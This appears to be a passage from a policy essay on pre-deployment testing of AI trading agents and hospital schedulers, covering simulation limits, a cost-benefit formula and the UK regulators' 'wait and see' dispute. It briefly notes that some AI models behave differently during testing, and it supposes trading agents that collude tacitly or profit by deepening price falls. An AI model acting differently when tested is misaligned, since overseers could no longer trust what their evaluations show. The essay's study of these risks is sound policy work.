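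Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to smooth out small price movements but make extreme ones worse. A crisis that once took days or weeks might then take minutes or hours. If this theoretical prediction is right, neither past flash crashes nor a calm market is a good guide to the harm AI could cause. The first premise is therefore fairly weak for past flash crashes and stronger for a fall that spreads through debt, though no learning agent is known to have caused such a fall.

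The harm from a late diagnosis develops slowly, but it may be permanent. If a tumour spreads during a four-month delay, correcting the hospital's schedule does not reverse the spread. Managers would have time to step in, but they might not know there was a problem. Everyone watching a market notices a crash within minutes, whereas the ten clinics in the earlier example could have 30 extra late diagnoses a year without anybody connecting them to the scheduler.

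Many failures in both sectors are small and easy to reverse, so it makes sense to wait for them to appear. If a scheduler sends two patients to the same room on its first morning, for example, the staff will complain and someone will fix it by noon.

### Losses, lawsuits and supervisors

Firms already have strong reasons to prevent failures that hurt them. In August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent large numbers of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. British rules also make senior managers accountable for what their part of the firm does, including the technology it uses. David Geale of the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, told MPs on the Treasury Committee that "somebody is on the hook" when a firm deploys AI (*Oral evidence*, 2025).

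Knight deployed the software and bore most of the losses itself, so a firm's self-interest does not guarantee good testing. Self-interest is an even weaker safeguard when the harm falls on others, as when an agent profits from deepening a fall in prices or when many firms' agents cause the fall together.

Hospital patients would also find it hard to hold anyone liable. A patient who sued over a late diagnosis would generally have to show that the schedule caused the delay and that an earlier appointment would have changed the outcome. Many patients would not know that a program had ranked them.

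Danielsson and Uthemann argue that rewards and punishments become less effective when the agent is an algorithm that optimizes only its objective. But a fine can still influence the manager who sets that objective, if the manager understands what the agent does. Tom Mutton, a Bank of England director, told the Treasury Committee that only 34% of managements in a survey felt they fully understood the complexities of the models they used.

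Competition can also discourage testing. Danielsson and Uthemann note that firms gain an advantage by removing people from decisions, because people cannot supervise at machine speed. A firm that holds its agent back for three months to test it may likewise lose business to one that doesn't. A rule requiring both firms to test removes that disadvantage. Hospitals compete less, so the case for requiring them to test depends more on harm that nobody records.

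### How far to trust a simulated market or hospital

Goldstein trusts simulated markets because an agent's learning rule works the same way everywhere, but the people around the agent may change their behaviour after seeing what it does. Traders who notice that an agent always sells after a 3% fall can sell just before it does. Patients who discover that cancelling and rebooking gets them an earlier slot may start doing so. A simulator includes such reactions only if its designers thought of them or gave the simulated people a way to learn them.

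Officials are hard to simulate too. According to Danielsson and Uthemann, policymakers like to keep their intentions vague, the people in charge change, and even they do not know how they will react until they face a particular crisis. An agent therefore cannot learn those decisions from records of past crises. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI will be least reliable when its decisions matter most.

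Testers have the same problem because they cannot rehearse the next crisis in detail. But Danielsson and Uthemann trace all crises to the same three weaknesses: too much borrowing, a rush for cash under stress, and a system too opaque to show where the risks lie. A tester can vary the severity of each in a simulator without predicting what will trigger the next crisis.

Some failures will still be unforeseen. Reuters' *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026) reports a consensus among central bankers meeting in Portugal that AI could create problems they cannot yet imagine. Some AI models also behave differently during testing.

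A failed test is usually more informative than a pass. Suppose that 10% of trading agents have a serious flaw, and that a test catches 60% of the flawed agents but also wrongly fails 5% of the sound ones. An agent that fails then has a 57% chance of being flawed. For an agent that passes, the chance drops from 10% to about 4.5%. If the simulator leaves out how people react and so catches only 20% of flawed agents, a pass lowers the chance only to 8.6%, and a regulator would be wrong to treat it as proof of safety.

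An unrealistic simulation can still reveal a harmful tendency in an agent. The Q-learners that left a sound fund had given too much weight to a few bad results, and a developer can check any agent for the same tendency. In scheduling, some checks, such as reading the weights in the reward, do not need a simulator.

Mutton told the Treasury Committee that preventing every error would be impossible, so regulators have to balance prevention against detection and recovery. This is sensible for a bank's computer failure, because customers regain access to their accounts afterwards. Hospitals have more reason to focus on prevention, because correcting an error helps less once a cancer has spread.

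### What delay costs and when testing pays

While a hospital tests a new scheduler, patients remain in the old system, which may be as bad as the one in Phoenix. A simple comparison takes this into account. Testing pays if

p × d × L > C + T × b

Here p is the chance that the agent has a serious flaw, and d is the chance that the test finds it. L is the harm the flaw would do before someone noticed and stopped the agent. C is the cost of the test, T is the delay in months, and b is the average benefit lost per month of delay. The formula assumes that developers can easily fix a flaw once they find it.

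Suppose a trading agent has a 5% chance of a flaw that would cost $100 million in total across everyone affected. A test costs $1 million, takes three months and has a 60% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. Once deployed, the agent would save the firm and its clients $0.5 million a month.

The hospital example counts only late diagnoses, not the money spent on testing. A new scheduler for ten clinics has a 10% chance of a flaw that would cause 60 extra late diagnoses over the two years before anyone noticed it. On average, the scheduler would prevent two late diagnoses a month compared with the old system. A three-month test would find the flaw half the time, and a one-month test 40% of the time.

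| Case | Average harm avoided | Cost of testing and delay | Does testing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading agent, counting everyone's losses | $3.0 million | $2.5 million | Yes |
| Trading agent, if the firm and its clients bear only a fifth of the losses | $0.6 million | $2.5 million | Not for them |
| Scheduler, three-month test | 3 late diagnoses | 6 late diagnoses | No |
| Scheduler, one-month test | 2.4 late diagnoses | 2 late diagnoses | Yes |
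| Scheduler, three-month test with a good written rule in the meantime | 3 late diagnoses | 1.5 late diagnoses | Yes |

The second premise matters because the trading firm would skip a test that is worth doing for society. For the hospital, a long test does more harm than good unless something better than the old system can run in the meantime. The last row assumes that a written rule provides three quarters of the scheduler's benefit, which is plausible given how well simple rules did in the simulations. A hospital that objects to delay should therefore explain why it can't use such a rule while it tests the agent.

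The results depend on numbers that nobody knows well. The trading test costs more than it saves if the chance of a flaw is below about 4%. But if one flawed agent in a hundred would set off a crisis costing $50 billion, the average harm from a flawed agent rises by $500 million, and testing saves more than it costs even if the chance of a flaw is only 0.7%. This calculation is valid only if the test is as good at finding the flaws that cause crises as it is at finding ordinary ones. A single firm's test probably isn't, because whether a flaw causes a crisis depends heavily on what other firms' agents do.

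A hospital or firm can launch an agent in stages. Starting the scheduler in two of the ten clinics would provide roughly a fifth of the benefit and risk about a fifth of the harm while testing continued. A trading firm could similarly begin with small orders. Testing also becomes cheaper when several firms or hospitals share a simulator.

### The dispute over "wait and see"

The public argument about whether to act early has mostly concerned finance. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, the Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury for a "wait and see" approach. The MPs believed this approach exposed the public and the financial system to potentially serious harm, Jones (2026) reports in *Financial services exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks*. They called for AI-specific stress tests, according to BusinessWorld's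 *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*.

In Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), a letter dated 1 April, the Bank rejected the charge. Breeden agreed that stress tests are valuable and described two projects. The Bank is developing scenarios for how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and the main financial markets, to inform its wider stress tests. It is also working with authorities abroad to simulate when trading agents might herd. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was partly satisfied with the Bank's reply. Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, reports that she was more critical of the Treasury, which had not committed to bringing major AI and cloud suppliers under special supervision by the end of the year.

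Breeden's letter is a good answer to the accusation that the Bank is merely waiting. But neither project examines the agent a firm is about to use. The FCA offers firms facilities for testing their AI, though the example its data chief gave the Treasury Committee was a customer chatbot.

Commons reports that Hall told the committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk yet. He said the task was to monitor how AI use developed and to ask whether the Bank had missed a risk. That was reasonable while firms gave agents little authority, but a quiet market is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If a crisis has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is a 96% chance that two years will pass without one. If trading agents doubled the yearly risk to 4%, that chance would still be 92%.

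Hall also made the best case for relying on existing rules. He told the Treasury Committee that rules about outcomes suit a fast-moving technology, because firms know what regulators expect and those expectations stay the same when a firm adopts a new tool. Geale added that regulators miss things if they become too prescriptive. The EU's yearly stress test is an example, because it checks a system's capacity but not its policy. The FCA took a similar position in April, and Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks* quotes its statement that AI's "groundbreaking nature" demands a move away from traditional rules and guidance.

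Industry support for this view is weaker evidence. Breeden cites a 2022 consultation in which many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to adopting AI safely. Firms have an interest in avoiding new rules, and an absence of barriers does not mean the protections are adequate.

Hall would reconsider if AI brought a new risk rather than a development of an existing one. Crowding into the same trades is an old risk, and general duties to avoid disorderly trading cover it, at least in principle. Collusion without communication is more plausibly new. Rules about outcomes also work poorly if nobody measures the outcome until much of the damage is done. In June, Breeden said that the existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that relying on a person to check every action is unlikely to be realistic.

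Barr has warned of similar dangers before. Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Says AI's Speed Presents Risks at Wide Scale* (2025) reports his concern that agents told to maximise profit may converge on the same strategies. That November, he worried that the United States would lower its guardrails too far, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Calls for Guardrails as Financial Sector Adopts AI* (2025). TNOnline reports that in the 2026 speech he added that customers' AI agents could speed up a bank run by moving deposits at the first sign of trouble, though he remained optimistic about AI with suitable controls. His warnings support the premise that failures might be serious, but do not show how likely they are.

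Danielsson and Uthemann are more pessimistic about the authorities, which in their judgement are "already losing an arms race with the private sector". They propose that central banks prepare emergency lending that starts automatically when prices fall by a set amount. Agents that expected this would have no reason to adopt strategies that pay only if prices fall further. Such lending could limit the harm from flaws that testing had missed, although investors might borrow more if they expected a rescue.

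Another of their proposals could find failures that separate tests miss. An authority's AI system would ask each firm's system how it would respond to an event, add up the answers, report the result back and ask again. Suppose the twenty funds from the earlier example have triggers at 98, 97.5, 97 and so on, and each sale lowers the price by 0.5. One fund would sell in each round. An exercise that stopped after two rounds, as a similar Bank of England exercise with financial firms did, would end with the price at 97 and 18 funds still to sell. Automated systems could run all twenty rounds and show that the price would fall to 88. The authority would need each firm to connect the agent it actually uses, and to repeat the exercise whenever an agent had learned enough to change its answers.
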